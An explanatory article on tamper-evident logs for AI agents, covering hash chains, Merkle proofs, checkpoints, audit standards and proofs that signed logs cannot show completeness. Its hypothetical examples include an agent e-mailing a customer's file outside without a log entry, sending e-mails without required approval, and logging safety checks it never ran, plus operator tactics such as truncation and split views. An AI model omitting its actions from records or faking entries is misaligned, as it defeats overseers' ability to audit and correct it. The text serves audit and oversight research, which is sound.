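# Selective omission in tamper-evident records of AI system behaviour

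## What a tamper-evident record of an AI system is

A tamper-evident record is a log built so that readers can detect any later change to its entries. Engineers build such logs for AI systems, especially AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions such as querying databases, sending email or running code. When an agent does harm, the people who have to judge the matter were not there, and the log is often the main account of what the agent did.

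Such a log protects *integrity*, meaning that the entries have not changed since the writer committed them. *Completeness* is a different property, meaning that every event within a stated scope has an entry. Financial auditing makes a similar distinction. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the auditing standard ISA 315 separates the question of whether the recorded events happened from the question of whether every event was recorded.

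Someone can hide an event from the readers of a tamper-evident log by leaving out its entry, without altering any others. This is called *selective omission*. Some in-scope events or records are missing, while those that remain are true and unaltered.

### Who writes what

An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that runs the model in a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt (a model call) and gets back a reply that may specify an action. If it does, the harness carries out the action with a tool (a tool call), returns the result to the model and repeats the process. The harness usually writes the log as well, so the same program performs the actions and records them.

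Entries vary in how much they record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields per action: the action the model proposed, the guardrails that checked it and their verdicts, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources and environment behind it, the versions of the code involved and, where one agent works for another, who asked whom. The design deliberately omits the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. An entry with less detail can be nearly useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but neither the query nor the data returned.

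The *developer*, the company that trained the model, has its own records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says these should cover the training data and training runs, the evaluations, the approvals and waivers behind a release, the deployments and the incidents. Its hypothetical example is a bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which fine-tuned version was live that day, which prompt templates were active and who approved them. The paper says that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads, and no single organisation controls the model's whole lifecycle.

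| Record | Usual writer | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls and tool calls | The harness | The operator, i.e. the organisation that runs the agent |
| Approvals of an agent's actions | The harness, or a separate authorization server | The operator |
| Effects outside the agent, such as a delivered e-mail | The system that carried out the action, such as a mail gateway | Whoever runs that system |
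| Training runs, test results, release approvals | The developer's staff and tools | The developer |
| Incidents | Staff of the operator or developer | The same organisation, and a regulator once someone reports the incident |

Most readers of the record are outside the operator's organisation and consult it after the events it describes. A customer wants to know what happened to their data, an auditor tests a claim the operator has made, and a regulator checks compliance with a legal duty, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems allow automatic logging.

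A record's writer and its holder can be different. In an example from Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. Three programs write records that could be used to check this claim. The agent logs its actions, an authorization server logs the permissions it grants, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. But all three records reach the auditor through the firm. The operator supplies the agent's log, its identity team exports the grants, and its IT department exports the deliveries. So an event can be missing because a program didn't record it or because people left it out when choosing which files to hand over.

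### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, always produces 32 bytes. NIST, the US standards institute, expects the functions it approves to make it computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a hash specified in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. Changing one comma in a contract changes its hash, so anyone who kept the old hash can tell that the contract has been altered.

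A digital signature ties a message to a signer. The signer uses a private key to compute a tag for the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced that tag for exactly that message. This check establishes who vouched for a statement, but not whether the statement is true.

A *hash chain* is a sequence of entries in which each contains a hash of the one before it. With e_i for the i-th entry, H for the hash function and || for joining two strings end to end, the rule is

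`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

with some fixed starting value for h_0. Each hash depends on the new entry and on the previous hash, which in turn depends on everything earlier. The latest hash is thus a fingerprint of the whole log up to that point, order included.

Checking a chain means going through its entries in order, which is slow when a log holds millions of entries and the auditor needs to check only three. A *Merkle tree* arranges the same fingerprints differently. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a to d, the root is H(H(a || b) || H(c || d)). Altering any entry changes the root, and a short list of hashes is enough to prove that a particular entry is in the tree.

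A *checkpoint* is a signed statement of a log's size and root hash at one moment. pkg.go.dev, the documentation site for Go packages, describes a checkpoint format with a few lines of text giving the log's identity, number of entries and root hash, followed by a signature. Checkpoints are small enough that an operator can send one to an outsider every hour, and they don't reveal the entries. The outsider can later check the log against them.

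### Four actions, three entries

Suppose a customer-service agent opens a customer's file, looks up a refund balance, saves a draft reply, and then e-mails the entire file to an address outside the company. Its harness logs the first three actions but not the e-mail.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so a toy rule will have to stand in for H. Write each entry as a three-digit number, start from h_0 = 0, and let each new hash be the last three digits of 37 × h_(i-1) + 11 × e_i. (Nobody should use this rule for anything. A schoolchild could forge it.)

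| Entry | Number e_i | Stored hash | Recomputed hash if 530 becomes 531 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open customer file | 214 | 354 | 354 |
| 2. Look up refund balance | 530 | 928 | 939 |
| 3. Save draft reply | 126 | 722 | 129 |

An auditor who receives the log recomputes the hashes from its three entries and gets 354, 928 and 722. These match the stored values, so the chain verifies. If someone later changes 530 to 531 in entry two, the chain no longer verifies, because the auditor gets 939 for that entry instead of the stored 928. The error carries through to entry three, where the auditor gets 129 instead of the stored 722.

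A careful forger would also replace the stored hashes and hand over 354, 939, 129, which form a consistent chain. Signatures don't prevent this if the forger also holds the signing key. The latest hash therefore has to be recorded somewhere the forger can't change it. If someone outside the forger's control noted down 722 at the time, the forgery can be detected because the rewritten chain ends in 129 instead.

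None of this helps detect the fourth action, because the third hash depends only on the starting value and the three entries. The hash is 722 whether the agent stopped after saving the draft or went on to email the customer's file to a stranger, so an outsider who holds a copy of 722 can't tell which happened. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, because the harness numbers only what it writes, and the sequence one, two, three has no gap. The missing action doesn't have to be the last one. If the harness had skipped the refund lookup and logged the other three actions, it would have computed a different but equally valid chain. Zhao proves a general version of this result under an explicit model.

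Deleting an entry that the harness has already written is riskier than never writing it. If an entry is removed from the middle of the log, the next hash no longer matches. Removing entries from the end is easier. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain missing its newest entries still verifies, because every remaining link is intact. But a reader who holds a hash or checkpoint that covers the deleted entries will notice that the log has shrunk. An action that was never recorded has no entry for a hash or checkpoint to cover.

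### From lab notebooks to untrusted machines

The hash chain came from work on how to date digital documents. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the inventor's lab notebook, whose dated entries run in order through sewn-in, numbered pages "with no pages left blank". Tampering with such a notebook leaves marks on the paper. A digital file can be changed without leaving such marks, so Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to time-stamp the data itself that would be reliable even if the time-stamping company was dishonest.

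In their scheme, a client sends the service only the hash of a document, which keeps the document private. The service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's number, the hash and linking information from the previous certificate. The service cannot forward-date a document, because the certificate would have to include data from requests that have not yet arrived. It cannot back-date one either, because other clients already hold the certificates issued after the earlier date. The service could still fabricate a chain of false certificates long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) introduced trees of hashes so that certificates would take less storage and less work to check.

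Omission was hardly a worry in that setting, because a client who wants to prove a document's date has every reason to submit it, and one who forgets hurts only their own case. The party that keeps an audit log, however, may gain from leaving an entry out.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, applied the hash chain to audit logs kept on a machine that an attacker may one day capture. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the mechanism. The machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For every entry, it extends a hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code over the new chain value. It then hashes the key to get the next one and irretrievably deletes the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry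 501. Because the hash can't be reversed, the attacker can't recover the earlier keys needed to forge entries 1 to 500. The attacker can delete those entries, but the trusted computer will notice at the next contact.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure protects entries written after an attacker captures the machine, which then "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants". *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey repeated the caveat that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

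Schneier and Kelsey's scheme protects entries written before a break-in, on the condition that the machine behaved properly until then. An agent's harness may not meet that condition. The refund agent's harness failed to write an entry during normal operation, without any break-in, either because of a bug or because its operator wanted it that way. Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder has the same limit. They guarantee the integrity of events that reach the recorder, but list completeness as an explicit non-goal, so some events may never reach it. In their tests, the recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (showing different histories to different readers), all of which act on existing entries. It raised no false alarms and took a median of about 48 microseconds per event.

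### How much protection agent logs have

Most agent logs fall well short of the flight recorder. Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a record on four levels:

- Level 0: nothing. Anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: append-only. Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds the individual entries.
- Level 2: hash-chained. Changing one entry invalidates the links after it.
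- Level 3: signed. A third party can verify entries or batches without relying on the system that produced them.

Only two of the surveyed approaches offer any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. One of them, the hash-chained audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues, tracks a model's lifecycle rather than an agent's individual actions. The survey mostly covers research, such as safety benchmarks and runtime guards, so it is weak evidence about the software that companies run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that thirteen of sixteen deployed agent frameworks keep nothing an outsider can check, and the other three keep only a log that the runtime itself writes. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre at NIST, a US government agency, also names audit-trail integrity as a gap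 and calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

Speed does not seem to be the obstacle. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a level 3 firewall that intercepts each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model itself typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Aegis is their own tool, so an independent replication would be welcome, but the margin is wide. Operators who delay signing do lose protection, however, because signing an old log today protects it only from today onwards and cannot show what happened to the entries before then.

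All four levels grade what can happen to an entry once it exists. Nian and colleagues use a separate measure for missing actions, the share of policy-relevant actions that have an entry. If the refund agent's harness had signed each of its three entries, the log would reach level 3 on integrity and score three out of four on this measure. But an auditor with only the log couldn't calculate that share, because the log doesn't show that there were four actions.

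## Why an unaltered record may still be incomplete

A reader can check a record's integrity, meaning that it hasn't been altered, with the record and a trustworthy old hash. To check its completeness, the reader has to compare it with what happened, which they must learn from another source.

Integrity and completeness don't guarantee each other. If a log has an entry for every refund and someone later edits an amount, the log is still complete but has lost its integrity. The refund agent's three-entry log has its integrity but is incomplete.

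Completeness also depends on what belongs in the record. The accountancy body ACCA gives the ISA 315 definition as "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded". Applying this definition requires a rule for what should be recorded. A log that records every tool call is complete under a rule that covers only tool calls, but not if the rule also covers the model calls in between.

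### Where an entry can go missing

An entry can fail to reach a reader at any of six points. The table follows the refund agent's fourth action, the e-mail to an outside address, through each of them.

| Point of loss | What happens to the e-mail's entry | What could reveal the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | The harness sends the e-mail and writes nothing | Someone else's record of the same e-mail |
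| Lost or dropped before commitment | The harness writes an entry, but a crash or a person removes it before any hash or checkpoint covers it | Someone else's record, or a gap in numbers that someone else assigned |
| Cut off the end | The operator removes the newest entry and hands over the first three | An outsider's checkpoint that covers all four |
| Hidden from one reader | The operator shows a regulator four entries and the customer three | A comparison of the two readers' checkpoints |
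| Withheld on request | The log has four entries, and the operator discloses the contents of three | The log itself, if the auditor can see that a fourth entry exists |
| Outside the scope | The operator promises a complete log of database calls, which an e-mail is not | A careful reading of the promise |

Omissions are hardest to detect when nobody recorded the event or its entry disappeared before being committed. For example, Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder seals events into batches, usually of 100 in their tests, and links each batch to the one before. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one points to a batch that no longer exists, but an event suppressed before its batch is sealed can't be detected from the log alone.

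Numbering the entries can help reveal omissions if the party that might leave entries out doesn't assign the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems with several agents, puts separate recording programs at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each program numbers the events on its own channel, so a dropped entry leaves a gap in the sequence. An action that avoids all five channels gets no number, and the design assumes this doesn't happen.

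Instructing the agent to log everything it does gives even weaker assurance that the record is complete. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that a bug or a compromised operator could let an action happen without a log entry. The paper considers a log complete by construction only if the system must commit each entry before the action can take effect.

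It is easier to notice when an operator withholds content that an auditor has requested. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event under its own key, so that an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys. The log still holds a short record of every event, with the tool's name and the time, so the auditor can see that the other 997 exist. But the auditor can't tell from the log whether the operator is withholding the content or has lost it. If the encrypted content is lost and nobody kept a copy, the hashes prove only that it existed.

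Drawing the scope narrowly takes no technical skill and can be legitimate. The firm in Zhao's example states that a person approves every external e-mail, but the version an auditor can check covers only e-mails with attachments, in one month, under one version of one policy. Someone who remembers the original statement and hears that the claim passed will think the auditor checked more than that.

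### Two histories with the same log

Zhao turns the problem of unwritten events into a proof. It concerns claims of the form "every in-scope action met the stated policy". Before anyone reads a record, the parties fix the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. There are three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one in-scope action violated the policy.
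- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the records captured every in-scope action, and each action complied.
- *Undecidable*: anything else. The auditor then names the missing record.

The proof rests on a model with four premises.

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an in-scope action, but it never records an action that it didn't take.
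2. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, is outside the audited party's control. It accurately records what passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge its records.
3. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
4. A record that counts as complete holds every event of its kind in its period.

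A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these premises. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Under the same-records lemma, a sound rule must return "undecidable" if it reads identical records in two worlds and the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule has the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong in one world and "contradicted" in the other. For example, the refund agent's three-entry log is the same whether or not the agent sent the file.

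The coverage corollary generalises this. A sound rule never returns "supported" if, in every world, one more violating action could have taken place without changing the independent records that the rule reads. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the extra violating action could have taken place and the audited party could have omitted it. The claim would then be false but the records would be the same, so the lemma applies. A rule that reads only the operator's own records always meets the corollary's condition, because it reads no independent records.

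According to the integrity corollary, signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by outsiders can't justify the verdict "supported" under the same condition if they cover only the entries that the audited party submitted. Omitting an action changes neither those entries nor a checkpoint computed from them, so the record still passes verification.

The corollary follows almost directly from its condition. If some independent record would have changed had a violation taken place, the corollary no longer rules out support, but it doesn't guarantee support either, because Zhao's corollaries give only necessary conditions. A sufficient condition needs more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

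The standard of proof is also very high, since a sound rule is never wrong. Financial auditors need only reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level under *ISA (NZ) 500*, the External Reporting Board's New Zealand version of the international standard on audit evidence. A reader who accepts some risk can learn something from a clean log, but how much depends on how likely the harness was to omit a violation. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent sent a file outside. A clean log, signed or not, lowers that to about 0.1% if the harness fails to log one violation in a hundred, but leaves it at 10% if the harness omits every violation.

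A single authenticated record of a violation refutes the claim that every action complied, no matter how many other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have shown any violation during the period.

When the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the auditor has to know that nobody gave the approval, not just that the file doesn't contain one. In these cases, Zhao's result on refutation therefore requires the log of approvals, which is a separate record from the agent's, to be complete for the relevant period.

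### The March e-mails

Zhao applies the three verdicts to invented records, without running an agent. The claim is that every e-mail with an attachment that a document agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a *grant*, a permission from the authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the e-mail.

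The auditor first checks the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows e-mail to any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration can't settle the claim, because it shows what the agent could do but doesn't record what it sent. The auditor then examines individual e-mails.

| E-mail | What the records hold | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The authorization server logged a person's approval of it at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. Recipient and attachment hash match throughout. | Complied |
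| tx-23 | The agent's log holds a confirmation from its own chat interface and names no grant. The gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period and holds no matching grant. | Violated P-7 |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the e-mail to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. | Undecidable |
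| A fourth e-mail | The gateway logged a delivery from the agent's account. The agent's log has no entry for it, and the server has no matching grant. | Undecidable |

The e-mail tx-23 is enough to contradict the March claim. The interface recorded a confirmation click under a user's account, but the agent's own software wrote that record, and the policy requires a grant. Zhao proves in another corollary that if the policy requires a person to approve each action and the independent records don't show that approval, no sound rule returns "supported", because the records could look the same if nobody had approved anything. The verdict does not establish whether the user meant to send the file.

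No surviving record shows a grant for tx-31, but this does not establish a second violation, because a grant may have been in the hour of log that the firm lost. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure and does not decide whether the e-mail was a violation.

The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but it lists only three external e-mails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four. The missing entry may be a selective omission. The agent may have sent the fourth e-mail by a route that the harness doesn't log, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it, because people use the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could tell which of these happened.

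The March claim is not supported at any stage of the case. Even without tx-23, the auditor could support it only by matching every March delivery in the gateway's log to a grant, with reason to think that the log is complete. One compliant e-mail such as tx-19 would not be enough. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real or simulated records. The proposed test would involve planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that is correct.

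### Which end to start from

The auditor found the fourth e-mail because they began with the gateway's log. If they had begun with the agent's log, they would have looked up its three entries, found a delivery for each and seen nothing wrong.

Auditors call this the direction of testing, and they test ISA 315's two assertions in opposite directions. *Occurrence* means that the recorded events happened and, in ACCA's list of the assertions, that they "pertain to the entity". To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the record and looks for the events behind them. To test completeness, the auditor picks items that ought to be in the record and checks whether they are. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from the Australian auditing standards board, describes both procedures. The second condition of occurrence matters for agents too because the account is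 shared. The fourth e-mail was certainly sent, but it is unclear whose it was.

XRB illustrates the point with a company that may leave unpaid bills off its books to look healthier. An auditor can't find the missing bills by checking the recorded ones, but may find evidence of them in suppliers' statements, later payments and records of goods that arrived without a matching invoice. Similarly, an AI agent's operator gains by leaving the agent's unapproved e-mails out of the record.

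Enlarging a sample drawn from a log doesn't help an auditor find omitted entries, because the sample can include only entries that are in the log. This is true even if the auditor examines all of a million entries. AUASB states more generally that extending a procedure is appropriate only if the procedure is relevant to the risk in question.

Finding a suitable list to start from is hard. SAICA (2017), guidance from the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants, tells auditors to identify what should have been recorded and use that as their source. The source can be a list that the company's own system generated, but the auditor has to document why it is suitable, and the guidance cites inspections that found audit files without any such evidence. It is easy to rely on an unsuitable list when checking an agent's record. An export titled "all e-mails sent in March" looks like a second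 source, but if the operator produced it from the harness's log, any e-mails missing from the log will also be missing from the export.

Zhao recommends tracing the agent's log entries to the gateway to test whether the logged events occurred, and tracing the gateway's deliveries back to the agent's log to test whether the log is complete.

### If the premises fail

All the conclusions from the March case depend on a second writer who is accurate and independent. Zhao's model assumes such a writer, but real second writers may be neither accurate nor independent.

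The independence of the three records is doubtful because they all come from teams in the same firm, and an executive above those teams could tell each one to leave out the same e-mail. AUASB warns that confirmations may be less reliable when they come from a party related to the company under audit. XRB generally treats evidence from independent outside sources as more reliable, but notes that an outsider who doesn't know the subject may be no help.

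An outside writer can also refuse to record events. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that users, agents and outside services each keep records, which an independent auditing service collects and signs. Their text is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that writes Internet standards, and has no official standing. They state that the design doesn't solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened at its boundary, or of operators colluding across all the roles.

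An accurate record can be incomplete even when everyone is honest. The mail gateway recorded the fourth e-mail correctly, but in too little detail to identify the sender. It also records only what passes through it, so it would not have recorded the file transfer if the agent had uploaded the file to a website.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is plausible for damaging entries, since few operators would make up a violation of their own policy, but much less plausible for reassuring ones. An agent could log a safety check it never ran, and a hash chain would protect that entry just as well as a true one. Dai and colleagues planted both fabrications and omissions in their experiments, and a hash chain over the harness's own log detected neither.

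The corollaries on coverage and integrity mostly still hold without these premises, because their proofs need only the possibility of omission, and a careless gateway makes it easier for violations to go unrecorded. The verdicts that Zhao allows depend more on the premises. The finding against tx-23 relies on the agent's own entry to show that the agent, not a colleague on the same account, sent the e-mail. If the operator could invent entries, that would no longer be certain. If the authorization server had lost a single approval, a compliant e-mail would look like a violation. An auditor who wants to rely on a refutation should therefore ask how the second writer's records might be wrong, as well as whether the agent's are.

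### Proof and suspicion

Convincing a third party that someone is to blame for a gap takes more than finding the gap. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) studies this problem in networks of computers that belong to different organisations. In its system, each computer, or node, keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. Several other nodes regularly fetch the log and replay it through a correct copy of the software to check whether the node behaved correctly.

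The logs are hard to falsify because the sender and recipient of each message give each other signed evidence that they logged it. The sender attaches its latest log hash, signed, which covers its entry for the message. The recipient acknowledges the message with a signed hash that covers its own entry. If either node later produces a log without its entry, that log won't match the hash it signed.

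Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server that has ten units of storage to lend and grants eight to one client and five to another. Each grant looks fine to the client that receives it. But when the auditing nodes compare the two signed grants and ask for the log, the server can't produce one that justifies both. It can't falsely record that the first client returned its units, because an entry for a received message must include the sender's signature. It also can't keep a separate log for each client, because the two wouldn't join into one chain. Anyone given this evidence can check the signatures and replay the log without having to trust the auditing nodes. The paper's term for a node in this position is *exposed*.

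Suppose the server never answers a request. The client has no signed reply to show as evidence, and a slow network would look the same. The client can ask the auditing nodes to forward the request, and if the server still doesn't respond, they mark it as *suspected*. Other nodes can then refuse to deal with it until it answers and the suspicion is withdrawn. A node that doesn't hand over its log is also marked as suspected. Its old signatures show that the entries must exist if the node is honest, but they don't show whether it is refusing or just unreachable.

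The difference between exposed and suspected nodes matters more as time passes. Nodes eventually discard old log entries, after a period that Haeberlen and colleagues put at months or longer. An exposed node stays exposed, because the proof remains valid without the discarded entries. A node that was only suspected may become trusted again, though it would have had to stay silent for most of that period. Such silence is a real drawback for a server but perhaps not for a company waiting for an investigation to end.

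Silence can still count as evidence, and XRB notes that an auditor may use management's refusal to provide a requested statement in this way. But a signed statement is more useful because other records can show it to be false. In the March case, the agent's log lacks an entry for the fourth e-mail, which on its own has several innocent explanations. If the operator had signed a statement that the agent sent exactly three external e-mails with attachments that month, a gateway record that tied a fourth to the agent would show the statement to be false. An auditor can therefore gain a good deal by asking for totals before showing the operator a second record.

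PeerReview's log replay works only if the software always does the same thing with the same inputs, which language-model agents generally don't. PeerReview's exchange of signed receipts doesn't depend on this, so it could still work between an agent and the services it calls.

More fundamentally, PeerReview catches only misbehaviour that affects an honest node, directly or through a chain of messages. If a faulty node sends a message that reveals its fault to another faulty node, the recipient can choose not to report it. Haeberlen and colleagues consider faults that no honest node can observe to be of little practical relevance, since the faulty nodes appear to the honest ones to be behaving correctly. That is reasonable for a file-sharing network, where the honest nodes are the ones that need protection. It is much less reassuring for the refund agent's customer, who has no node in the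 network. The customer's file went from a harness that didn't log the transfer to a stranger with no reason to report it.

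## What inclusion and consistency proofs can detect

The refund agent's customer has no copy of the agent's log. An outsider can realistically keep only a checkpoint, but anyone who holds one can ask the operator for two kinds of proof, both short lists of hashes. An *inclusion proof* shows that a given entry is in the log covered by a given checkpoint. A *consistency proof* shows that a later log contains all of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

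### An inclusion proof with eight entries

Suppose the harness keeps running after the unlogged e-mail, and its log grows to eight entries. This example reuses the toy rule from the hash chain. Each entry's three-digit number serves as its hash, and two neighbouring hashes combine into the last three digits of 37 × left + 11 × right.

| Level of the tree | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 214, 530, 126, 407, 850, 319, 673, 945 |
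| Pairs | 748, 139, 959, 296 |
| Groups of four | 205, 739 |
| Root | 714 |

The operator signs a checkpoint with size 8 and root 714. An auditor who holds it asks for proof that entry 6, with hash 319, is in the log. The operator sends the entry and three hashes: 850 for entry 5, 296 for entries 7 and 8, and 205 for entries 1 to 4. The auditor works up the tree:

- 850 and 319 give 959.
- 959 and 296 give 739.
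- 205 and 739 give 714, the root in the checkpoint.

If the operator had altered entry 6 so that its hash was 320, the same steps would end in 191. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million entries (about 2^20), the operator sends about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports tests of a tree-based log with 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes, whereas a hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 a second for old events it had to fetch from disk.

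Unlike the toy version, their tree also puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log with a given root. It does not show whether the entry is true or which other entries exist. Crosby and Wallach add that this log may differ from the one other readers see or the one the operator presents later.

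### From four entries to eight

An auditor has an old checkpoint that covers four entries and has root 205. The newer checkpoint covers eight entries and has root 714. Since the first four entries fill the left half of the new tree, the operator needs to send only one hash, 739. The auditor combines 205 with 739, gets 714, and knows that the new log starts with the same four entries.

A checkpoint taken after three entries takes more work to check, because three entries don't fill half of the tree. Its root was 062, which is 748 combined with 126. The operator now sends 748, 126, 407 and 739. The auditor first rebuilds the old root from 748 and 126, then uses the same two hashes, with 407 and 739, to rebuild the new one: 126 and 407 give 139, 748 and 139 give 205, and 205 and 739 give 714.

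Suppose the operator changes entry 2 from 530 to 531 after signing the four-entry checkpoint. The new root is 773, and the operator needs a hash that combines with 205 to give 773. Under the toy rule, 108 works, and a forger could find it in a minute. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a hash.

A consistency proof covers the entries that the older checkpoint commits to. It doesn't restrict what the operator appends afterwards or chooses not to append.

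### Cutting off the newest entries

An operator that wants to hide entries 6 to 8 can delete them and sign a checkpoint with size 5 and root 935, which is 205 combined with 850. The shortened log is a valid Merkle tree, so a new reader has no reason to doubt it. A reader with the four-entry checkpoint doesn't either, because 850 is a valid consistency proof from 205 to 935. Only someone who holds a checkpoint for six or more entries can tell that the log used to be longer.

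Ma and Tsudik described this *truncation attack* in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) and found that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme is vulnerable to it. An attacker who takes over the machine after entry 500 can hand over a log that stops at entry 490. The trusted computer can detect the missing entries only if it has the expected entry count. The attack is realistic because an intruder most wants to remove the entries from just before the break-in.

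Ma and Tsudik's remedy is a single running tag for the whole log. For each new entry, the machine computes an authentication code with its current key and hashes the code together with the old tag to get a new tag. It then replaces the old tag with the new one and erases the code and the key. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the tag for 500 entries, and would need the tag for 490 to pass off a log cut to 490 entries as complete. The machine also writes an opening entry, after registering the log with a trusted computer, so that nobody can delete the entire log and deny that it existed. A closing entry lets readers tell a log that ended normally from one that stopped because someone disabled it.

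This works against intruders but not against the machine's owner. Ma and Tsudik assume that the machine behaves properly until someone captures it, but an operator can keep a copy of every old tag in case it later wants to shorten its own log.

Crosby and Wallach instead treat the party running the log as untrustworthy, so their design depends on outsiders. Whoever submits an event receives a signed commitment, much like a checkpoint, and must immediately pass it on to auditors so that the submitter can't later help the operator remove the event. At least one auditor has to be honest, and every commitment has to reach an auditor who might check it. Entries that no outsider's checkpoint covers remain unprotected. If an agent's operator sends out checkpoints every hour, it can drop up to an hour of entries without being detected.

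Auditors can save work by checking a random sample of commitments, and Crosby and Wallach note that an operator who regularly tampers would almost certainly get caught. If auditors check one commitment in ten, an operator who tampers 50 times has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, but one who tampers once has a 90% chance. Hiding an embarrassing e-mail may require tampering only once.

### Two versions of one log

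An operator can also keep every entry but maintain two versions of the log and show them to different readers, which is called a *split view*. For instance, both versions might start with the same four entries, but entry 5 is a customer's complaint in the regulator's version and a routine lookup in everyone else's. Each reader gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs for their own version.

The operator then has to keep showing these readers separate versions permanently, because no later log can be consistent with both. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* calls this property fork consistency. Readers can discover the split at any time by comparing checkpoints. If two checkpoints signed by the operator have the same size but different roots, anyone can verify that it cheated. If the sizes differ, say 5 and 8, the readers need a consistency proof to compare them.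 If the operator doesn't supply one, the readers can suspect it but can't prove that it cheated, as with a suspected node in PeerReview.

Engineers call it *gossip* when readers' software exchanges checkpoints automatically. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) observed that most proposed transparency systems relied on gossip, but that the few existing gossip protocols weren't suited to near-term deployment. Agent logs add another difficulty, because a customer and a regulator may not know that the other reads the log.

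An independent party called a *witness* can do the comparing for them. The operator sends the witness each new checkpoint with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint the witness signed, and the witness countersigns only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any checkpoint that has too few countersignatures.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) introduces a version of this called CoSi for time servers, certificate issuers, logs and other services that sign statements. To deceive a reader who requires W countersignatures, someone who steals a log's signing key must also obtain the keys of W witnesses, or show the false statement to at least one honest witness and risk exposure. Readers can check the signatures offline, so the protection holds even if the attacker controls the reader's internet connection and blocks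 attempts to compare checkpoints.

CoSi combines the countersignatures into one signature of about 100 bytes. In tests, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, and adding the protocol to an existing certificate log server took a 315-line code change.

### When witnesses collude or are scarce

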